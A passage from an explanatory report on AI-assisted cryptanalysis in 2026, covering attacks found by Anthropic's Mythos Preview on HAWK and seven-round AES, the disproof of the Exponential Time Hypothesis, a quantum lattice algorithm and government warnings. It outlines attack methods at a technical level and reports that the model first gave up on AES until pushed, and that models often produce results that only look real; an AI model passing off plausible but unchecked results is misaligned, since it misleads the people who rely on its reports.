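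The attack remains exponential because the third and fourth steps both search for shortest vectors, and the computation each search requires grows exponentially with the dimension. The rest of the work takes polynomial time. For HAWK-512, the dimension falls from 452 to 257, which lowers the exponent in the estimate from 132 to 75. Designers could therefore restore the old security level by doubling *n*. Straznickas and Weis describe one failed attempt to halve the dimension again and leave open whether HAWK's remaining structure allows another way.

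On one processor core, their program recovered a key from a scaled-down version of HAWK in 19 seconds with *n* = 64 and 8.6 minutes with *n* = 128. For HAWK-256, it took a few hours on a server with 96 cores.

The designers published HAWK-256 as a challenge size for people to attack and never proposed it for real use. The program recovered the private keys for two HAWK-256 public keys, and every attempt succeeded. Anthropic's announcement gives the expected work as 2^38 operations, down from 2^64, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The paper instead compares the work for a single shortest-vector search, which falls from 2^62 to 2^38 on one measure (a factor of about 17 million) and from 2^74 to 2^52 logic gates on another (about 4 million).

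For the sizes meant for use, the paper estimates the whole attack in gates:

| Version | Block dimension before | Block dimension after | Gates before | Gates after, upper estimate | Gates after, heuristic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 2^81 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 2^147 |

The upper estimate uses the block dimension that the paper proves sufficient. The heuristic estimate uses smaller blocks, which are enough if lattice reduction works as well as it usually does in practice. Nobody has tried to recover a HAWK-512 key, and an attack requiring 2^108 gates is infeasible. But NIST's lowest security category requires about 2^143 gates, so HAWK-512 went from seven bits above the requirement to at least 35 bits below it. HAWK-1024 still meets the lowest category's requirement on both estimates, but its keys were designed for a much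 higher category.

### Withdrawal and rival attacks

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, and they reviewed it before publication. On 28 July, Anthropic announced the result on NIST's public mailing list. A cryptographer replied within about five hours that the attack was correct, and the designers withdrew HAWK roughly 17 hours after the announcement, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026). The designers had known about the attack for weeks, so the 17 hours does not measure how long they took to decide.

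They could have tried to repair the scheme by doubling *n*, but HAWK would have lost much of its main attraction, compact keys and fast signing. They could also have tried changing the number system. Straznickas and Weis list systems, built on powers of odd primes, that lack the new symmetry, but they estimate that a weaker version of the attack would still reduce the block dimension by about 28%. The attack does not carry over to Falcon, a related signature scheme that NIST is standardising, or to ML-KEM or ML-DSA.

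On the same mailing list that summer, Hengyi Luo posted another attack, which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had produced with minimal human guidance, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). The preprint, at first anonymous, was dated 17 July, 11 days before Anthropic's announcement. Luo's attack takes a different mathematical approach and needs blocks of 3*n*/4 + 1 dimensions, or 385 for HAWK-512. This makes it weaker than Anthropic's attack but an improvement on 452. By early August, Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026) had published another attack that needs blocks of the same dimension as Luo's.

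Several approaches could therefore have found HAWK's weakness by mid-2026, and someone would probably have discovered it that year even without Mythos Preview.

### Seven rounds of AES

The AES result improves a meet-in-the-middle attack that Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean published in 2013. The attacker guesses parts of the key at both ends of the cipher, strips away the outer rounds and compares what remains with a table prepared in advance.

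The table describes the four middle rounds. Suppose 256 messages enter those rounds identical except for one byte, which takes every possible value. The attacker records one byte of each result, which gives a list of 256 bytes. There are 2^2048 possible lists, but four rounds of AES can produce only a tiny fraction of them, and the 2013 attack needs a table of just 2^88 lists. The list computed from the ciphertexts appears in the table if the attacker has guessed the outer key bytes correctly, and almost never does otherwise.

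The amount of computation depends mainly on how many guesses the attacker has to test. In 2010, Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir noticed that one key byte affects only the order of the list. They stored how often each value occurs and ignored the order, so the attacker no longer had to guess that byte. Nasr and Carlini report in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* that Mythos Preview found a way to eliminate another byte, at the other end of the middle rounds, for which the 2013 attack had to try all 256 values.

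This byte is harder to remove because an S-box lies between it and the table. But the AES S-box has a simple formula. It takes the reciprocal of a byte, in a special arithmetic with 256 elements, and then applies a linear step and adds a constant. Nasr and Carlini show that the values the attacker can compute, *g*, and the values the table's builder can compute, *d*, are therefore related by

*g* = *s*²/*d* + *s*,

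where *s* is an unknown byte that is the same for the whole list. Subtracting one *g* from another removes the added *s*, and dividing one such difference by another removes *s*². Mythos Preview used this to construct a fingerprint of the list that does not depend on *s* or on the order of the values. The attacker looks up the fingerprint instead of the list. The model named the method the Möbius Bridge, after the mathematical term for formulas of this type.

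AES's designers chose this formula for the S-box partly because it provably resists differential cryptanalysis, but the regularity that provides this resistance also helped a different kind of attack.

Removing a byte cuts the number of guesses by a factor of 256, but computing fingerprints the obvious way takes about 2^19 table lookups per guess, which would cancel the gain. Mythos Preview found several optimisations that reduce this to about 2^8.6. The attack's running time falls from 2^99 encryptions to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how one counts partial operations, which makes it about 200 to 800 times faster.

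Nasr and Carlini also timed the main components of both attacks on the same machine. The new attack was about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published, but only about 115 times faster when they gave the 2013 attack the same optimisations. Some of the 360-fold gain therefore comes from better programming, which also speeds up the old attack.

The attack still needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, and collecting them takes longer than the computation that Mythos Preview made faster. A variant that balances data, time and memory lowers the largest of the three from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a gain of 2.7 bits, or a factor of about six. According to the paper, the same trick can't remove a second byte because every other unknown byte passes through the step that mixes four bytes together, which destroys the simple relation. There is thus no obvious way to extend the attack to an eighth round. The best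 known attack on all ten rounds is only about two bits better than trying every key.

### How the model found them

The two projects had different operators and degrees of supervision. For HAWK, an Anthropic researcher with a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in lattices ran a group of Mythos Preview agents in a closed environment with mathematical software and published papers. The researcher mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas or which software library to use. Two agents came up with the decisive idea together. One considered it but rejected it as infeasible, the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours.

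In the paper's disclosure, Straznickas and Weis say that most of the mathematical discoveries were AI-assisted and that their own role was mainly to direct, organise and verify. They also thank HAWK's designers for helping them credit earlier work properly, which they say is harder when a model has assembled the argument.

For AES, a second researcher built a scaffold in which Mythos Preview could propose hypotheses and test them by experiment. At first the model made no serious attempt, reporting that there was "nothing easy to find" in the most-studied block cipher. The researcher replied that models tend to treat the problem as impossible and need a lot of prompting. Mythos Preview then rewrote the scaffold's instructions to demand new ideas. It began to make progress on six rounds of AES, and the researcher asked why it wasn't attempting seven rounds.

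Over the next three days the model produced several hundred million tokens (word fragments) and received three substantive prompts, none of which contained any mathematics. The researcher first told it to stop looking for simple attacks, then refused its request to switch to another cipher, and finally wrote that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The Möbius Bridge appeared three days later, and the model spent a few more days refining the attack. By then it had written about a billion tokens.

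Anthropic's *Mythos Preview’s Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026) records the session that produced the idea. The agent was told to act as an inventor and find a new kind of attack on six rounds, as original as differential cryptanalysis had been in 1990. It could not use any of five known families of attack, including meet-in-the-middle attacks, as its main approach. Earlier agents had tried about 200 variants from those families without improving on any published record, though they had proved that many approaches could not work. The new agent had 30 processor cores and 24 hours. Its idea ended up improving a meet-in-the-middle attack, although it had been looking for something else. Mythos Preview rewrote this account for readability, so the account is better evidence of what the agent did than of how it reasoned.

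Each result cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for model access. This excludes the researchers' time, which was several hundred hours for AES.

Anthropic describes the AES discovery as almost entirely autonomous. That is fair for the mathematics, but *An improved attack on 7-round AES* points out that the model didn't choose to study AES or to publish anything. The researcher also insisted on seven rounds and didn't let the model change its target, and both decisions mattered a great deal. Left alone, the model would have given up, and it had reason to expect failure, since seven-round attacks with this much data had not become faster in 13 years.

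### Checking an attack that nobody can run

Anyone can check the HAWK attack by generating a HAWK-256 key, running the program and seeing whether the recovered key produces valid signatures. The AES attack would need 2^105 messages, so Nasr and Carlini had to test it in parts:

- They proved that the right key always produces a matching fingerprint, apart from rare exceptions that they count separately.
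- For one secret key, they tried all 2^32 values of four key bytes. Only the correct value matched.
- They ran the whole attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight keys they tried.
- They ran it on real seven-round AES with two shortcuts. The program used the secret key to pick suitable messages, and it built the one correct table entry instead of all 2^88. It recovered the key in all 50 trials.

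They also had a computer-checked proof that wrong guesses rarely match by accident. The proof assumes that wrong guesses behave like random data, and it covers the full fingerprint, while the attack stores only a shortened one. The evidence on false matches in the actual attack is therefore experimental. Several researchers who developed the earlier attacks, including Dunkelman, Derbez, Jean, Keller and Shamir, commented on a draft.

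The model found the core idea in tens of hours, but checking took Nasr and Carlini nearly a month, partly because they are not specialists in cryptanalysis. They think they could have finished ten times sooner if software could verify such attacks automatically, and they call for cryptographers to formalise their techniques to make this possible. On NIST's mailing list, Saarinen argued that AI-assisted attacks should always come with a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a smaller target. Daniel Apon, a cryptographer who had confirmed the HAWK result, proposed a common standard for judging such claims before they overwhelm human reviewers.

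### Other ciphers

Anthropic's announcement also summarised preliminary results that had no accompanying papers. The largest improvement was on LEA, a cipher for low-power devices that is part of an international standard. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations. Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2^30 (about a billion) messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Because this attack can be run in practice, Anthropic is much more confident in it than in the AES attack, though some keys are harder to recover and the researchers had not yet worked out why. They were still studying an extension to 14 rounds.

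The model also found a practical key-recovery attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent-128. Published attacks on six rounds had needed more than 2^70 message pairs and 2^90 decryptions. The model improved known attacks on the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1 by less than a factor of ten.

The LEA result changes the assessment of its cipher more than the AES result does. People had already attacked 13 rounds of LEA, so the new attack does not reduce the cipher's margin in rounds. But the earlier attack was theoretical, and anybody with a desktop computer could carry out the new one, which suggests that specialists had not looked very hard. LEA has received much less attention than AES, and *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* argues that the real risk is in ciphers that hardly anyone has examined, such as proprietary designs in industrial equipment.

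Some attacks worked on complete schemes. In the tests for CryptanalysisBench, two Claude models independently found a way to recover the full 128-bit key of SpoC, an authenticated encryption scheme, with only two queries. Another model found an error in the published security proof of KINDI, a public-key scheme, and built a working attack. Neither scheme had become a standard, and both had received far less scrutiny than AES.

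Saarinen also reported new records against challenge versions of McEliece, an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes. The AI-assisted work used a variant of another researcher's published method. Other results followed later in the year, including the hash collisions found by Liu and colleagues' agents and Anthropic's quantum attack on certain structured lattices.

### Could language models break the ciphers in use?

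The cryptographer Matthew Green, who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, considered the attack on HAWK much the more important of the two main results. HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard, and the attack demonstrably works. It combined known tools without introducing new mathematics, and Green thinks AI excels at this kind of task. He called the AES attack a small increment and doubted whether its speedup would survive a complete implementation. Nasr and Carlini's timings partly address that doubt, but they cover only components of the attack.

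In Green's experience, advanced models produce real results but are even better at producing results that only look real. He expects the need for human checking to slow progress for some time. Computer-checked proofs only partly remove that need, because an expert still has to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly.

On symmetric ciphers, Green is reassuring. Designers deliberately make them messy, and he doubts that many more hours of machine effort will untangle them without entirely new techniques. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, takes this argument further and gives five reasons:

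- The ways in which designers assemble ciphers and hash functions from smaller parts are secure.
- The parts themselves have no mathematical structure to exploit. The hash function BLAKE3, for instance, is a long sequence of additions, bit rotations and bitwise combinations, with no simpler description.
- Nearly all attacks on such designs are forms of differential cryptanalysis, which people have explored so thoroughly that a new class of attack is unlikely.
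- Much of this work is empirical. Researchers measure statistical biases that they can't fully explain, so a model would have to design, run and interpret experiments.
- Specialists have spent thousands of hours on these ciphers, mostly on failed attacks that they never published.

Aumasson's argument about structure is strong, though he has a stake in the question because he helped design BLAKE3. The AES attack fits the argument well, because it exploited the one component of AES with a neat algebraic formula. Aumasson makes an exception for hash functions such as Poseidon, whose designers deliberately used simple algebra.

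The argument from experiments is weaker. Agents already run their own experiments, and both the LEA attack and Liu and colleagues' collisions depended on programs that worked when run. The LEA attack also shows that past failures are a limited guide, since specialists had published nothing close to Mythos Preview's practical attack on 13 rounds.

Still, none of these attacks comes close to breaking a full, widely used symmetric cipher. Aumasson suggests that the most significant AES result may be that Mythos Preview found nothing stronger than a faster seven-round attack. Even the nine-round version of AES-128 that Aumasson once proposed would have two more rounds than that attack covers. However, this evidence comes from one model and about a week of searching, and models have improved since July.

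Aumasson also says that language models won't break any established cryptographic scheme, but the five reasons mostly concern symmetric designs. Public-key schemes can't avoid structure, because the holder of the private key needs an easy way to reverse a calculation that is hard for everyone else. Green notes that cryptographers have found only a handful of suitable problems and that too few people have studied them to rule out better attacks. He sees particular room for progress on lattices and error-correcting codes, which are newer to cryptography than factoring.

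Many organisations are only now moving to post-quantum schemes based on such problems. Green thinks this is the best possible time for machines to become good at cryptanalysis, because designers can still replace a weak scheme before the world depends on it, provided that the machines do not undermine all the candidate problems at once. Green and Aumasson also expect defenders to benefit. Green hopes that AI will help to design stronger ciphers, and Aumasson has used language models to check security proofs in papers from Eurocrypt 2026, a leading cryptography conference. The models found flaws in most of the proofs, though a flawed proof does not necessarily mean that the result is false.

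## What have AI proofs done to the theory beneath encryption?

The attacks on HAWK and AES each concerned one algorithm, but in October and November 2026 AI systems also overturned two broader beliefs about which mathematical problems are hard. A model at OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture theorists had built on since 1999. Claude models at Anthropic then found that a quantum computer could solve certain structured lattice problems far faster than by any earlier method, if the lattices are enormous. Neither result makes any encryption in use easier to break.

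### A conjecture about switches

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, describes the puzzle with on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to find a setting of the switches that satisfies every rule, or to show that there is none. Ten switches have about 1,000 settings, and each further switch doubles the number. Researchers had found methods faster than trying every setting, but their running time still grew exponentially.

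In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no algorithm could avoid this growth. Their exponential time hypothesis (ETH) states that, for some constant *c* greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*), where *n* is the number of switches. The constant could be tiny, so an algorithm that took 2^(*n*/1000) steps would have been a major advance and still consistent with ETH. But a single subexponential algorithm, meaning one whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, is enough to disprove it.

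OpenAI announced such an algorithm on 26 October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is 2 raised to a constant times

*n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*).

The algorithm also works when each rule involves four, five, or any other fixed number of switches, and it counts all the solutions instead of finding just one. It disproves both the original hypothesis and a stronger version about these longer rules.

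As *n* grows, log log *n* grows more slowly than √(log *n*), so the exponent becomes a smaller fraction of *n*, but extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the hidden constant set to 1, the exponent is still about 0.97*n* for a million switches and 0.66*n* for 2^100 switches.

Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of the two algorithms tries every setting, and so saves no time, on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 switches and rules. That threshold has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. No computer could store a puzzle large enough for the algorithm to save time.

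### Checking the disproof

OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Szeider checked the formal statement the day after the announcement and found that it expresses the intended result with a slightly weaker bound. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Lean version has the square of log log *n* where the paper has log log *n*. The exponent still grows more slowly than *n*, so the weaker bound is enough to disprove ETH.

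OpenAI had also asked Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, to lead an outside effort to understand and verify the result. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis. OpenAI neither paid the group nor asked its members to sign confidentiality agreements. 许 reports that Impagliazzo found the first version impossible to read, so the group prepared a clearer one before publication. The group also plans to write a proof that people can follow from beginning to end.

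Other researchers soon simplified the argument. Anthropic released its own proof after OpenAI's, and within two days of the announcement Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted versions that gave up some speed for clarity. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof in 18 pages. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore ideas, but that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own.

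A conjecture that had stood for 27 years therefore turned out to have a fairly short disproof. A short proof is much easier to find once you know that some proof exists, so the specialists had not necessarily been careless. But they had reason to take those years of failure to disprove ETH as evidence for it, and cryptographers rely on the same kind of evidence for their own assumptions.

### From 3-SAT to encryption

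The security of widely used encryption never depended on ETH. The hypothesis was about the hardest puzzles of each size, but a cipher is secure only if nearly every randomly chosen key is hard to find. Even if ETH had been true, somebody could have found a fast way to factor large numbers and broken RSA.

The disproof also leaves open whether P equals NP, because equality would require polynomial-time algorithms. Popular AI gives the example of 2^√*n*, which is subexponential but eventually exceeds every polynomial. Theorists have lost many conditional results. For example, ETH implied that finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another takes exponential time in the size of the network. Such proofs now start from a false premise, though the problems themselves may still be hard.

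Methods for solving 3-SAT can be used to attack encryption, because anyone can translate a cipher into switches and rules whose solution is the key. This approach is hopeless against AES because the translation needs switches for the tens of thousands of elementary steps in testing a key, as well as for the 128 bits of the key itself. With the hidden constant set to 1, the new bound for 30,000 switches is about 2^30,000, compared with 2^128 for trying every key. AES also has only three key sizes, so a theorem about what happens as keys grow without limit has little bearing on it.

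### Slightly subexponential attacks

This approach is more promising for problems that can be translated into puzzles not much larger than the key. Researchers soon applied the mathematics behind the disproof to two families of public-key problems.

One is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm, the problem behind the signature scheme ECDSA. At the end of October, Akshima, Kiltz and others in Bochum posted a subexponential algorithm for ordinary computers, as kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. Another paper followed on 24 November with a deterministic algorithm, which makes no random choices. 菅野, in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, examines whether it justifies the claim that ECDSA is broken. A subexponential attack does not by itself make a scheme unusable. Specialists have had one against RSA for decades, which is why RSA keys are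 so much longer than elliptic-curve keys.

The other family is structured lattices. In ordinary Learning with Errors (LWE), each sample needs its own list of *n* random numbers. In Ring-LWE, the simplest structured version, one list is enough for *n* samples. Each further list is the previous one shifted by one place, with the last number moved to the front and its sign flipped. With *n* = 256, a public key can then contain 256 random numbers instead of 65,536.

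*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) derives an attack that ordinary computers could run against some versions of Ring-LWE. Its title page names ChatGPT as the author, "with a lot of prompting from" the cryptographer Nigel Smart. If the errors stay within a fixed range, the exponent in the attack's running time grows in proportion to *n*/√(log *n*). When *n* rises 64-fold, from 256 to 16,384, the exponent rises about 48-fold, so the improvement is small and longer keys remain an effective defence. The main derivation covers secrets made of zeros and ones, and it takes its central theorem from the earlier papers without reproving it. The paper gives no key size at which the attack would overtake lattice reduction, because the method inherits the extremely large thresholds of the ETH algorithm.

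A month before ETH was disproved, Hu (2026) had already published a slightly subexponential attack on some unstructured versions of the lattice problem LWE, in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*. The attack's exponent grows like *n*/ln ln *n*, and it needs only slightly more than *n* samples. Hu points out that the analysis does not directly apply to ML-KEM, because it requires every sample to have its own independent list of random numbers.

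### Anthropic's quantum algorithm

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. These results are separate from the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December without publishing details. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems, with a much larger speedup than those from the disproof of ETH.

Cryptographers had reason to be wary of such announcements. In April 2024, Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm that would have solved LWE in polynomial time. *A quick post on Chen's algorithm* reports that within days Chen announced a bug he could not fix, which Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had found independently. In August 2026, Daniel Simon proposed another way to attack lattices with a quantum computer. fprox later added the answer "No!" to the title of *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*.

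Anthropic's papers were easier to trust. They came with proofs in Lean, according to Basis Desk's *Anthropic Open-Sources Lean 4 Cryptanalysis Proofs* (2026). Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) reports that Anthropic also sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks before publication. Three independent researchers confirmed the attack to NPR, and one called it a surprise "as a theoretical matter" (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

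The algorithm attacks module lattices, which ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. These schemes arrange their numbers in blocks of *n*, and the number of blocks is the rank, *k*. Ring-LWE has one block, while ML-KEM's versions have two, three or four. Within a block, numbers follow the shift-and-flip rule, which mathematicians describe as multiplication in a power-of-two cyclotomic ring. HAWK uses the same family of number systems.

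Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical attacks on lattice schemes ignore this algebra and treat a structured lattice like any other. Anthropic's algorithm exploits it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers who assess such findings, gives the running time in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Ignoring smaller factors, it is

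*n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*),

where poly(*k*) is a polynomial in the rank. If the rank stays fixed, this becomes *n*^O(log *n*), which is quasi-polynomial: faster than any exponential but slower than any polynomial.

The quantity *n*^(log2 *n*) grows slowly because it equals 2^((log2 *n*)²). When *n* doubles from 256 to 512, the exponent rises only from 64 to 81, whereas the exponent of an ordinary exponential attack would double. Designers who enlarged the blocks to restore security would therefore get much less protection against a quantum computer than they had expected.

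### Why ML-KEM and ML-DSA still stand

A quasi-polynomial attack eventually becomes faster than an exponential one as keys grow, but this can happen at key sizes far larger than any in use. To illustrate with two invented formulas, suppose an old attack takes 2^(*n*/4) operations and a new one takes 2^((log2 *n*)³).

| *n* | Exponent of the invented old attack | Exponent of the invented new attack |
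|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 512 |
| 1,024 | 256 | 1,000 |
| 8,192 | 2,048 | 2,197 |
| 16,384 | 4,096 | 2,744 |
| 65,536 | 16,384 | 4,096 |

At *n* = 256, the new attack would be worse by a factor of 2^448. The two attacks are equal at about *n* = 9,100, and above that the new one is better by a growing margin. A theorist would be right to call it a breakthrough based on the bottom row, but an engineer whose system uses *n* = 256 would also be right to ignore it.

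ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 in every version and reach higher security levels by adding blocks. The new attack's speedup applies as *n* grows, so higher security levels don't bring these schemes closer to the sizes at which it would matter. Adding blocks also raises the rank, which appears in the attack's exponent, so the attack needs more computation.

CIRG estimated how many operations Anthropic's attack would need against the smallest versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, after using AI models to help optimise it. Under assumptions that favour the attacker, it would still need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations (2^1000 has 302 digits). Kyber's designers estimated that the best earlier attack would take 2^151 gates, so Anthropic's would take more than 2^849 times as many steps. Each quantum step also requires far more resources than an ordinary one.

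These figures also show that a growth rate of *n*^O(log *n*) is not enough to determine whether a scheme is safe, because the notation leaves out the constant in the exponent. At *n* = 256, a running time of *n*^(*c* · log2 *n*) is 2^(64*c*). If *c* were 1, the attack would take 2^64 operations, which would be alarming. A cost above 2^1000 means that *c*, which includes the effect of the rank, must be more than 15, ignoring smaller factors.

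Falcon, called FN-DSA in its standard, uses blocks of 512 or 1,024. Ryan considers these sizes, too, much smaller than the attack requires. Whether the attack works against a particular scheme also depends on the modulus, the size of the errors and the rank.

The attack would also need a very large quantum computer. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, estimates that the attack would need at least billions of logical qubits. Engineers have to build each logical qubit, the quantum counterpart of a reliable bit, from many error-prone physical qubits. Today's machines have only on the order of thousands of qubits. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) adds that the running times exceed the life of the galaxy.

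### The case for unstructured lattices

The other three papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. That theory goes back to 2005, when Oded Regev introduced LWE in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*. Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for LWE would yield a quantum algorithm for two standard lattice problems: estimating the length of a lattice's shortest vector, and finding a full set of short vectors that point in independent directions. The quantum algorithm would work on every lattice, so an attacker who could break randomly generated LWE keys could also use a quantum computer to solve the hardest cases of these problems, which had defeated specialists.

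Such a proof is only as reassuring as the assumption that the lattice problems it starts from are hard. The proofs for Ring-LWE and its relatives start from problems on structured lattices, the class that Anthropic's algorithm attacks. Regev's proof starts from problems on general lattices, which lack the shift-and-flip algebra that the algorithm exploits.

Anthropic also told CIRG that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, structured or not. CIRG treats this, together with the three supporting papers, as meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured schemes. A failed search by a strong model is a new kind of evidence. Its weight depends on how hard the model tried, since Mythos Preview found its AES attack only after repeated prompting. CIRG therefore asks AI laboratories to publish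 which systems resisted attack, what they tried and how much effort they spent on each.

Unstructured schemes are slower than structured ones, and the backup encryption scheme that NIST has chosen, HQC, uses error-correcting codes instead of lattices.

### Will the attack improve?

Anthropic says it is somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA over the long run because of the result, though it still considers them among the strongest public-key algorithms available. According to Otto, the company tested the method and concluded that it could not become a real-world threat.

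CIRG is less definite: it expects researchers to improve the attack in the near future, but considers it an open question whether the improvements will make any practical scheme easier to break. Ryan, who works at Trail of Bits, says the result does "not yet" break the standards, and thinks cryptographers should reassess the strength of the keys.

To match the 2^151 gates of the older attack on ML-KEM's smallest version, researchers would have to cut the new algorithm's exponent of more than 1,000 by a factor of at least 6.6. Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK-512 cut the corresponding exponent from 132 to 75, a factor of about 1.8. The comparison is limited because people had already refined the earlier attacks on HAWK, while outside researchers have had only weeks to study the new algorithm. Early versions of an algorithm often take unnecessary steps because their inventors are focused on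 proving a growth rate.

Ryan advises organisations that already use ML-KEM or ML-DSA to do nothing for now. Ryan considers the attack less of a risk than replacing keys or algorithms in a hurry, because a mistake could expose data. Standards bodies will need weeks or months to work out what the result means.

CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, at the highest security level each application can support. It also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and wants NIST to standardise more alternatives even if they are less efficient. Delay would leave data protected by older systems such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than Anthropic's attack on lattices would need.

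## What did AI laboratories and governments announce in December 2026?

Two days after Anthropic published its lattice papers, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in cryptography now in use. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, and the companies have not published them. Outsiders know about them mainly from a few short statements that governments and companies issued between 2 and 5 December.

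### Four days of statements

On 2 December the NSA, which both breaks other countries' codes and protects US classified systems, advised the owners, operators and vendors of those systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reproduces the main part of the press release, in which the NSA says that "Frontier SI companies" had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The NSA called these discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, "a significant threat". Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, told Newsweek that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum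 Encryption Threat*).

The same day, the NSA issued a calmer statement with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office. The three agencies had consulted the companies and judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then endorsed the government's guidance. Their *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) is two sentences long and does not mention any discovery.

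At first, many readers could not tell whether the warning was about the lattice papers. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on 3 December that it was about other algorithms, which are "currently in use". He called the discovery new and valid, but would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

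That evening, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) says he thinks NIST meant the published lattice work, which would mean the announcement did not address the secret findings.

Anthropic and OpenAI provided some of the missing details on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so software patches cannot remove them. NIST's post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and are unaffected. Both companies had expected to take several more years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography. They now plan to finish in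 the first half of 2027, with critical systems moved earlier.

### What remains secret

By 6 December, neither the companies nor the US government had named the affected algorithms or said whether the findings weaken or completely break them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). The agencies have also not said how much security margin the algorithms have lost or what an attack would cost (Hurst, 2026, *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*). The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot tell how long the government knew before it warned anyone.

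The companies did not say how much of the work the models did. A researcher who finds a weakness "while testing" a model might have done little more than encourage it, as with the AES attack, or might have supplied most of the mathematics. The companies also did not say whether both laboratories found the same weaknesses. If the weaknesses were the same, other groups with similar models may soon find them too, but if they were different, there may be more left to find.

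The NSA's technical guidance tells operators to find and remove several widely used methods, so some commentators have searched it for clues about what the laboratories found. The NSA does not describe those methods as broken or weakened in the guidance, and it does not currently approve any of them for national security systems, as Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026). Hurst, who has carried out migrations of this kind, notes that the alternatives the NSA still allows also appeared in its earlier guidance. The NSA would probably have recommended them even without a new attack, so its recommendations are weak evidence about the laboratories' findings.

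The evidence that the weaknesses exist is better, but it is less independent than it looks. Two rival companies and two governments agree about them, but the British learned of the discovery from the Americans, who learned of it from the companies, and nobody has said who checked the mathematics. The companies' decision to bring their own migrations forward by years is stronger evidence, because it is expensive. Outsiders still have nothing to test, whereas Anthropic released its lattice results with proofs that anyone could run through a proof checker. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports experts saying there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That is true of the public evidence, but it tells us little about findings that the companies have kept secret.

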